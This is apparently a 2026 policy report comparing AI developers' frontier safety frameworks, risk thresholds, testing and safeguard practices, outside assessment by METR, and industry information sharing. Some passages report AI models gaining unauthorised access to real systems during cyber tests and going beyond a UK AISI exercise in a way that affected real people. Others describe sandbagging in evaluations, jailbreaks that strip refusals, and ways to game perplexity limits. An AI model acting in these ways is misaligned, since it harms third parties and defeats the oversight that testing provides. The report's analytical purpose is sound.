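OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's still allows large cuts. If its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 61 and keep the promise. The main limit is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. It might reasonably conclude that weakening its safeguards would add little risk, since attackers could already turn to the rival. The duty to announce any change is more useful because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

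Google DeepMind has no special procedure for such cases. It considers rivals' models as part of its ordinary residual-risk assessment. If a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, the company assumes that its own release probably adds little risk. It applies the same reasoning to theft, and may accept weaker security if this matches what other developers apply to similar models. In 2025 it allowed such a comparison only with models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks, but the current wording omits this condition. Its rules on accepting risk do not require it to announce that a rival's weak safeguards influenced a decision. Google DeepMind justifies this approach by arguing that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

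Anthropic has the most elaborate rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says this is because, if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

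The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve Anthropic's Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what competitors' models already make possible. These disclosures would give the public a chance to see risk creep happening, but wouldn't stop it.

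Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, which is the most likely way for a race to the bottom to start. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

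Meta's rule is stricter on paper. Its framework uses comparable models to anticipate what a new model might do, but it doesn't lower the required level of safety when those models become less safe. The 2025 version, as the Forum described it, compared Meta's models with existing tools that included other frontier models. The current version compares them with what people could do without general-purpose AI, which is closer to a static baseline. At the highest threshold, however, Meta promises to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

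Amazon and Microsoft didn't need a clause about rivals, because their thresholds compared a model with what was already available, including rivals' models, from the start. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools, and its cyber threshold still had this wording in January 2026. Once a competitor releases a dangerous model, it counts as an existing tool, and the next model has to give more help to cross the threshold. This version is the most exposed to risk creep, because the threshold rises without any company deciding to change it.

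The situation these rules anticipate may already exist. FAR.AI found some leading models far easier to jailbreak than others. Each developer judges whether its own models are dangerous enough for this to matter, using capability tests that it runs and interprets itself. In 2025 the Forum suggested that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry norm, and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that norm is. This would expose a company that fell behind, but it wouldn't help if standards fell across the whole industry.

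### Thresholds based on computing power

Lawmakers have largely avoided these arguments by counting training operations. EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. As a rough illustration, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is well over the European threshold and just under the American one, which the same chips would pass after another 16 days.

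A developer can estimate this total before training starts, so it knows early which rules will apply, whereas it can discover a model's abilities only by testing the model. A compute threshold also stays the same whatever rivals release, so it works like a static baseline. It becomes a less accurate guide to capability over time, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

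Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. A distilled model can gain dangerous abilities with far less compute than its teacher model needed, while a very large model may have little knowledge of pathogens. The Forum's cyber report noted that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework independent of the legal compute thresholds.

Developers also need rules about which computation to count, such as whether to include abandoned training runs or the computation that another model used to write the training data. According to Rijo, California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief called *Measuring Training Compute* in May 2024, nine months before its first brief on thresholds for safety frameworks. By 2026 it was suggesting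 that developers use computation to pick out the models that need attention, then run benchmarks to see whether each one is a real advance on a reference model. That seems sensible, because an inaccurate first filter does less damage if a better test follows it.

### The proposal to measure perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

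To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability that the model assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the correct word a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three places. The product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

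Like the companies' own frameworks, the proposal would require safeguards once a model reached a set level, but all developers would share one level and one measure. Perplexity is also easier to apply than capability thresholds, because nobody has to decide whether a model's help to an attacker is "significant". Developers would still have to use the same test passages, because legal documents and poetry give very different scores. Public passages could end up in the training data, and keeping them secret would require outsiders to trust whoever held them.

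Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Companies that cheat on a benchmark usually want their models to look better than they are, but under this proposal they would want them to look worse. Suppose a model always gives the right next word a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could make the model spread probability slightly more evenly across words, so that the right word gets 0.4. Perplexity would rise to 2.5, although the model would still rank the right word first and know as much as before. Inspectors could catch a trick this simple by adjusting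 the probabilities back, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning may be the more serious one, because a company could exploit the weakness it describes without cheating. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the perplexity limit could use more of its computing power for reinforcement learning, and its models would keep becoming more capable. California's compute threshold makes this harder, since reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

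Perplexity could still help as an early warning, as the Forum recommends for computation, but it couldn't replace capability thresholds because it measures general skill rather than particular dangers. If one developer removed detailed virology from its training data and another left it in, their models could have almost the same perplexity on ordinary text, even though only one might be able to help someone make a weapon.

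## Shared practice for testing, safeguards and exchanging findings

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests a model against it. In three technical reports published between April and August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described how its members test models, add safeguards and bring in outsiders to check the results. The reports mostly describe what developers "may" or "typically" do. The table separates the few steps a company must take to claim it follows the guidance from the choices left to the company.

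| Stage | What a company must do to follow the guidance | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Connect its tests to specific ways that harm could happen, and explain how the results support its conclusion | Which scenarios to study, which tests to run, when to run them and what result counts as dangerous |
| Safeguards | Check that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level under realistic conditions | Which safeguards to use and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
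| Outside assessment | If it invites an assessor, give access that suits the task and protect sensitive information | Whether to invite anyone, whom to invite, what to show them and who pays |

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testing begins with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to do harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. Developers work with specialists to turn a broad concern, such as biological weapons, into detailed scenarios based on past attacks and what future models may be able to do. They use these scenarios to decide which tests are worth running, so a company that overlooks a scenario probably won't test for it.

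The quickest test compares the new model with an older one. It takes only days because it relies mainly on automated benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company already considers safe without safeguards, the company can usually stop testing. It can also stop if the two models score about the same and the new one will have the same safeguards. However, any mistake the company made about the older model carries over to the new one.

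If a comparison can't settle the matter, the company looks for bottlenecks, the skills that an attacker needs and usually lacks. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, one might be practical laboratory skill. If the model can't supply the missing skill, that is evidence against a serious danger. Even if the model can supply it, other obstacles may still stop the attacker. The company can then add safeguards as a precaution or test further. The Forum estimated that bottleneck tests take a few days to a couple of weeks. It also warned that they usually examine one model at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for practical details.

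The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack. To test for misuse by people, researchers often run a human uplift study, in which one group of novices gets the model and the usual online resources, and a second group gets only the online resources. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in a real attack, and the difference in their success rates is the uplift.

Uplift studies can overstate or understate risk. The organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone, so success in a study does not mean that an attack would work. A study with few participants can also miss a real effect. Because the studies are expensive, the Forum suggested running them periodically to measure the general level of risk, then applying the findings to representative models. A company that does this has to judge whether a new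 model is similar enough to the one studied.

In any of these tests, a model may have the ability and still score badly. It may refuse to answer, respond poorly to the tester's prompts or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Attackers can remove refusals with jailbreaks or cheap retraining, so developers often test a version that refuses less, sometimes after training it further in the dangerous skill. How hard testers should try to bring out the ability depends on the attacker they have in mind. Attackers' techniques improve after a model's release, so the Forum suggested leaving a margin for this or treating the results as valid only for a limited time.

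The right time to test depends on the danger. A novice can't misuse a model before its release, so a company can leave tests for novice misuse until late in development. Autonomous or deceptive behaviour, and abilities that would make the model worth stealing, could matter during training, so tests for these may need to come earlier. The Forum also advised earlier testing when developers expect a large jump in ability. Some companies skip these assessments for models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, unless the model specialises in an area such as biological sequences. Others release a model to a small group with precautionary safeguards while testing continues.

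Most developers separate the people who test a model from those who build it, and the Forum suggested that companies could also separate testers from those who make the final decision. It was less sure about preregistration, where testers write down their methods and scoring rules before they see results. Preregistration stops a company from changing the pass mark afterwards, but the Forum thought it sometimes undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. A company could deal with that by publishing its changes alongside the original plan, but the guidance doesn't ask for this.

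### Safeguards and their known weaknesses

The Frontier Model Forum sorted safeguards into five types, most of which have weaknesses that its members already know about.

| Type of safeguard | Examples | Weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Removing dangerous material from training data; making a trained model "unlearn" it | Users can restore the knowledge through prompts or further training, and the same knowledge has good uses |
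| Shaping how the model behaves | Training it to refuse dangerous requests | Jailbreaks get around it, and sometimes a few dozen harmful examples can undo it |
| Detecting misuse | Classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests and answers); human review | Attackers can split a task into harmless-looking steps or spread it across accounts |
| Controlling access | Identity checks; release in stages; limits on what the model can connect to | Checks cost legitimate users time and privacy |
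| Helping others defend themselves | Sharing threat information; supporting checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Other organisations have to act on the help |

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the benefit of doing so depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose refusal training and a classifier would each stop 90% of misuse attempts on their own. If their failures are unrelated, about 1 attempt in 100 gets past both. If every attempt that gets past the refusal training also gets past the classifier, 10 in 100 succeed and the classifier adds nothing. This is a good reason to test safeguards together as well as one at a time, and the Forum described both kinds of testing. It also noted that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have.

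Some developers and researchers have begun to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place by combining the effort needed to break them with experts' estimates of how many attackers would make that effort. The calculation shows which assumptions matter most, but the number of determined attackers is a guess.

The advice is thinnest for companies that publish a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't watch for misuse, check identities or withdraw access. The Forum acknowledged that these companies may need different practices, but it did not set out equivalent safeguards for them.

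### One biological assessment, two answers

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models and the same threshold, which is significant help to a novice in making a known biological weapon. Their threat models agree too. A novice can find general instructions, but can't work out why an experiment has failed, so both companies treat laboratory troubleshooting as the bottleneck. Both find that the new model beats its predecessor on biology benchmarks, and both move on to a bottleneck test. (All the numbers here are invented.)

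In a hypothetical case, experts score 80% on the troubleshooting test, while novices using either company's model score 60%. According to the Forum, a score "well below expert level" can be evidence that the bottleneck remains. Company A decides that 60% is well below 80%, concludes that its model has not reached the threshold, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. Company B expects better prompting to add 10 points within a few months, so it decides that the gap is too small to rule out the danger and pays for an uplift study.

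B recruits 40 novices and gives half of them access to the model. Without it, 2 of 20 finish the tasks, and with it 5 of 20 do. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +38 points. The model might make no difference, or it might make a novice several times more likely to succeed. B decides that it can't rule out serious help and treats the model as past the threshold. Another company could have concluded from the same study that there was no statistically significant uplift. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 8 to 22 points, which would be clear evidence that the model helps. The Forum recommends a sufficient sample size but doesn't give a number.

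B adds refusal training, a classifier and identity checks for biologists who need fuller answers. Its testers then take two weeks to find a jailbreak. B still has to decide whether two weeks is long enough to defeat the attackers in its threat model, and a rival might decide differently. Both companies have followed the guidance by connecting their tests to a scenario and explaining their reasoning. Yet a novice refused by B's model can use A's, which is just as capable and has much weaker protection.

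### What outsiders can check

An outside assessor could have challenged A's reading of the 60% score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and describes members' practices "rather than prescribed standards". Few organisations can do these assessments, and members want different things from them. The Forum described five ways to examine a developer's work.

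| Assessment | What the outsider does | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | A near-identical model, with the original prompts and scoring rules | Flaws in the tests' design |
| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what the developer thinks they do | Test designs and scoring methods | Errors that appear only when someone runs the tests |
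| Holistic review | Follows the argument from test results to the safety conclusion | Risk analyses, results and decision criteria | How safeguards perform in practice |
| Open-ended assessment | Runs tests of its own choosing | The model, sometimes with less safety training | Whatever the assessor's own methods handle poorly |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards | The model with its safeguards, and a list of known weaknesses | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |

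Outsiders can also design tests that a developer lacks the expertise to design. In that role they work as extra staff, so a company that advertises their help may not have had its conclusions checked.

Under this guidance, the developer controls access, and the Forum advises providing only the minimum information necessary. This keeps trade secrets and dangerous details confidential, but a developer may not know in advance which documents an assessor will need. *Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for rigorous third-party audits, calls instead for deep access to non-public information, continuous monitoring, and graded levels of assurance so that readers can tell a light check from a thorough one.

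The Forum's only statement on paying assessors is that the field needs "sustainable funding models". If developers choose and pay their assessors, an assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Government funding avoids that problem, but only a few countries have a testing institute, and a foundation's grant may not last. The Forum also wants some form of accreditation for assessors, which a new body such as the planned Standards Authority could provide.

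### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic is the fullest public example of outside assessment, though its access has varied from one review to the next. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, using its own measurements of the model and non-public evidence from the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, assessed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the claim. METR also published an updated review, which anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

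Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argued at length that the risk from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, was low. It argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. A reader who doubted one of these claims could still accept that the risk was low because of the others.

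In October, three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is a weak endorsement, because the protection provided by limited ability disappears as models improve.

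The researchers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company made no redactions, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic had, however, removed from the public version of its report some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

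Anthropic then changed the terms, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, with company hardware and office space. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the company cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, though it can still remove non-public information.

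In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating research. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

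Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their AI research. That is a reasonable fear, since faster research would intensify the race that safety rules are meant to restrain. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to keep the evidence secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason weighed more. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence. The public therefore knows where evidence is missing, but has to trust METR about what it shows.

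Five days after METR's November publications, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The disclosure shows how a company's position on a threshold can change within months and why an outsider's view of a borderline case is useful, though the timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the decision.

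Outside scrutiny can also improve a developer's own checks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests for cases in which its models had reached the internet, and found three incidents in which they gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, from January, whose records the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August because it was gathering records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

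Assessors can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle in a simulated network, with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. The Forum's advice on assessors' security focuses on protecting confidential information, but an assessor with a less restricted model also needs to contain it.

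### The information-sharing agreement

One company's discovery of a jailbreak is useful to every developer whose model has the same weakness. Members of the Forum spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections of a voluntary agreement to exchange such findings, which they signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

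- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyber attacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

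In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It did not publish how many warnings members had exchanged, how quickly they had done so, or which flaws companies had fixed as a result. In May it reported "concrete" improvements across member firms, again without giving an example.

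The agreement has not made members' safeguards equally strong. Google has taken part from the start, but FAR.AI could still jailbreak Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. A warning helps only if the company receiving it spends money on a fix, and the Forum's public accounts of the agreement mention no duty to do so. Developers outside the Forum, including xAI, have had less access to its benefits. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, but in May it still described the arrangement as a pilot among its six members.

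The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses for the information members share, all tied to safety or security. For instance, a member may use a rival's warning to improve its tests, detect attacks or write training examples that close a known gap. The Forum distinguished this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It argued that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but without that duty a company could warn five competitors about a dangerous ability before any regulator heard of it. The Forum said it was exploring ways to share information with governments.

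In 2026 three members of the Frontier Model Forum began using it to counter adversarial distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes several methods. A copier might ask the stronger model to explain its reasoning step by step and collect the answers as training data, submit its own model's reasoning for correction, or have the stronger model grade answers and explain the marks. Ordinary users do all these things too, so a single request rarely reveals a copier.

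FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a Washington think tank's brief, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced on 6 April that they would exchange information about Chinese-linked copying through the Forum. Pooling evidence makes sense because a copier that spreads its requests across three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each. But Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, pointed out in September that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which are much harder to trace than direct requests.

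Distillation fits less comfortably into a safety agreement than jailbreaks do, because the companies would want to stop even a copy with excellent safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that people largely regard one use of distillation by researchers as legitimate, so long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor (Toner, 2026). That condition protects a developer's business and has little to do with how dangerous the copy is. Antitrust law also limits how far rivals can cooperate against a competitor.

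The Forum's May account of the agreement does not mention distillation. The practice might count as a threat, since it often involves covert access that breaks a developer's terms of use. But the Forum has published only the agreement's categories and permitted uses, not its text, so outsiders can't tell whether the members amended it to cover distillation, how they decide whether a use serves safety rather than business, or what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information.

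## How similar company frameworks are, and which developers they cover

Twelve companies have published frontier AI frameworks, and six of them do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Research groups that have compared the twelve frameworks agree that the documents share a structure. The groups that looked more closely at the wording also found that companies using the same headings often act on different triggers and promise different safeguards.

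### Comparing the texts

METR checked each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and rules for updating the policy, and quoted the relevant passages side by side. In the December 2025 version it recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague clause counted as much as a strict one. The table gives METR's counts separately for the Forum's members and the other six companies (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI).

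| Element | Forum members with it (of 6) | Other companies with it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 6 | 6 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 6 | 6 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 6 | 5 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for withholding a model from release | 6 | 3 |
| Rules on when to test | 6 | 3 |
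| A promise to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 6 | 1 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |

Forum members have 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the others have 36. The list favours the members somewhat, because METR first compiled it in August 2024 from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even so, the other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have 26 of a possible 27. The counts for withholding and halting models are out of date. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

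Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies on how firm and detailed their frameworks were. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave phrases like "may consider" less credit than firm promises. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

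Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by adopting the best provision already in use for each criterion. That is three times the median, so a typical company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors. The gap was largest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%.

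The frameworks also have similar gaps. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger it hadn't already listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Some companies may do more than their frameworks describe, since the Frontier Model Forum has reported that some developers research emerging risks.

For the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. Anthropic got a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Anthropic and OpenAI were also the top two in SaferAI's scoring, but this is weak confirmation because the institute took its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

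*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks of the seven companies that had published at least two. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and found that companies had changed 306 of them in substance. In 230 of those cases (75%), they had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 new commitments, so those 230 cases made up slightly less than half of all the changes. Most companies gave some description of their revisions, but readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from those descriptions. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction.

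Every count or score therefore applies to a particular version of a framework. For example, Stelling and colleagues graded the policy that Anthropic published in May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

### The same headings, different triggers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the exact thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has no threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

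Two models from April 2026 each attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for this capability. Anthropic still held the model back, and released a safeguarded successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public only in June, according to the Future of Life Institute. But without a threshold, outsiders could not predict what Anthropic would do, or say afterwards that it had broken a promise.

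The companies' wording is closer on biological weapons. All three set their lower threshold around serious help to people with modest skills or resources. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as past this threshold, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its version of the threshold. Either the models differed or the companies read similar evidence differently, and no shared test could show which. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover every step toward a weapon. The wording can also mislead. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its upper biological threshold, taken literally, would already cover "many models", and that it would probably revise the text.

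For AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a single trigger to fit all three policies: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They started from OpenAI's threshold because it requires the most advanced abilities. Minimum standards built from existing policies tend to match the most permissive one in this way. Given METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, the proposed trigger would probably not have applied to Anthropic in November 2026, when the company said it had met its own threshold.

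Google DeepMind has made its threshold for AI research harder to compare with others. It used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, but Zhu found that the newer text refers only to "historical rates". The company described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the change.

Frameworks also differ in the baselines they use to measure risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that most compare a new model with existing AI, which can lead to risk creep. However, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI measure some dangers against a static baseline.

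Company frameworks differ most in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored both xAI and Anthropic 21% for how they analyse and evaluate risk, but gave Anthropic 41% and xAI 5% for the safeguards they promised. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute similarly found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI's policy is one of the few that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, so its thresholds may be easier to check than Anthropic's but have less effect.

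### Why the frameworks resemble one another

Several explanations are plausible, and each would leave different traces.

Most frameworks appeared after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, at companies that signed them, as we would expect if the commitments were the main cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of them announced that year. All twelve companies on METR's list signed, and well-known developers that did not sign, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, have no framework. But companies willing to publish may also have been the most willing to sign. Eight of the twenty signatories have not kept their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, while IBM and Samsung published narrower documents. The commitments also can't explain the structure of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, which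 came out in 2023.

Shared advisers can explain more of the similarity in structure. METR worked with Anthropic on the first policy, published its own proposal the same month, and now offers sample drafts and advice to other companies. SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, the only company outside the Forum whose policy has all nine elements on METR's list. G42 also came third in SaferAI's scoring, ahead of four Forum members. Good advice probably helped G42's score, but SaferAI was grading a text it had helped to write.

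Companies have also borrowed from one another. OpenAI has acknowledged taking some of its criteria for choosing risks from Meta. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's refers to a "basic relevant technical background". The similar phrases could also have come from a shared adviser, so the wording alone doesn't show that one company borrowed from the other.

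The Forum's influence is hard to isolate. Its first brief on frameworks came too late to have shaped the earliest ones. The Forum may well have helped Amazon and Meta, whose later frameworks include nearly everything on METR's list. But both joined only a day before the UK government published the Seoul commitments, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Both are also large enough to have written thorough policies without help.

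Californian law has clearly influenced recent company documents. OpenAI's compliance framework sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe than its Preparedness Framework does, and the lower threshold matches the figures in Californian law. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework follows almost word for word a Californian rule requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. However, the frameworks had taken shape before California passed its law in September 2025. Company practice also influenced legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did.

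Some similarities between company frameworks may have arisen without a common source. The Forum argues that governments everywhere already recognise the dangers its members' frameworks address, such as weapons of mass destruction. Any sensible company listing the worst things a model could do would probably include biological weapons and cyber attacks.

Better evidence would come from dated drafts, acknowledgements of outside help, and comparisons between companies covered and not covered by a new law. Zhu has published a collection of 43 versions of the frameworks, which would let researchers trace when a phrase first appeared and who used it next. For now, the order of events suggests that the structure came from the early policies and their advisers, that the Seoul summit spread it to more companies, and that the law is adding detail.

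### Developers outside the Forum

The table covers the twelve companies with frameworks and six developers without one. The scores come from SaferAI's assessment. The last column shows which of them appeared on the European Commission's list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2026.

| Developer | Country | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Signed the EU code |
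|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% | No |
| Meta | United States | 21% | No |
| Google | United States | 20% | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | 18% | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | 18% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | United States | 16% | No |
| xAI | United States | 16% | Safety and security chapter only |
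| Magic | United States | 11% | No |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | No |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | Yes |
| Mistral | France | No published framework | Yes |
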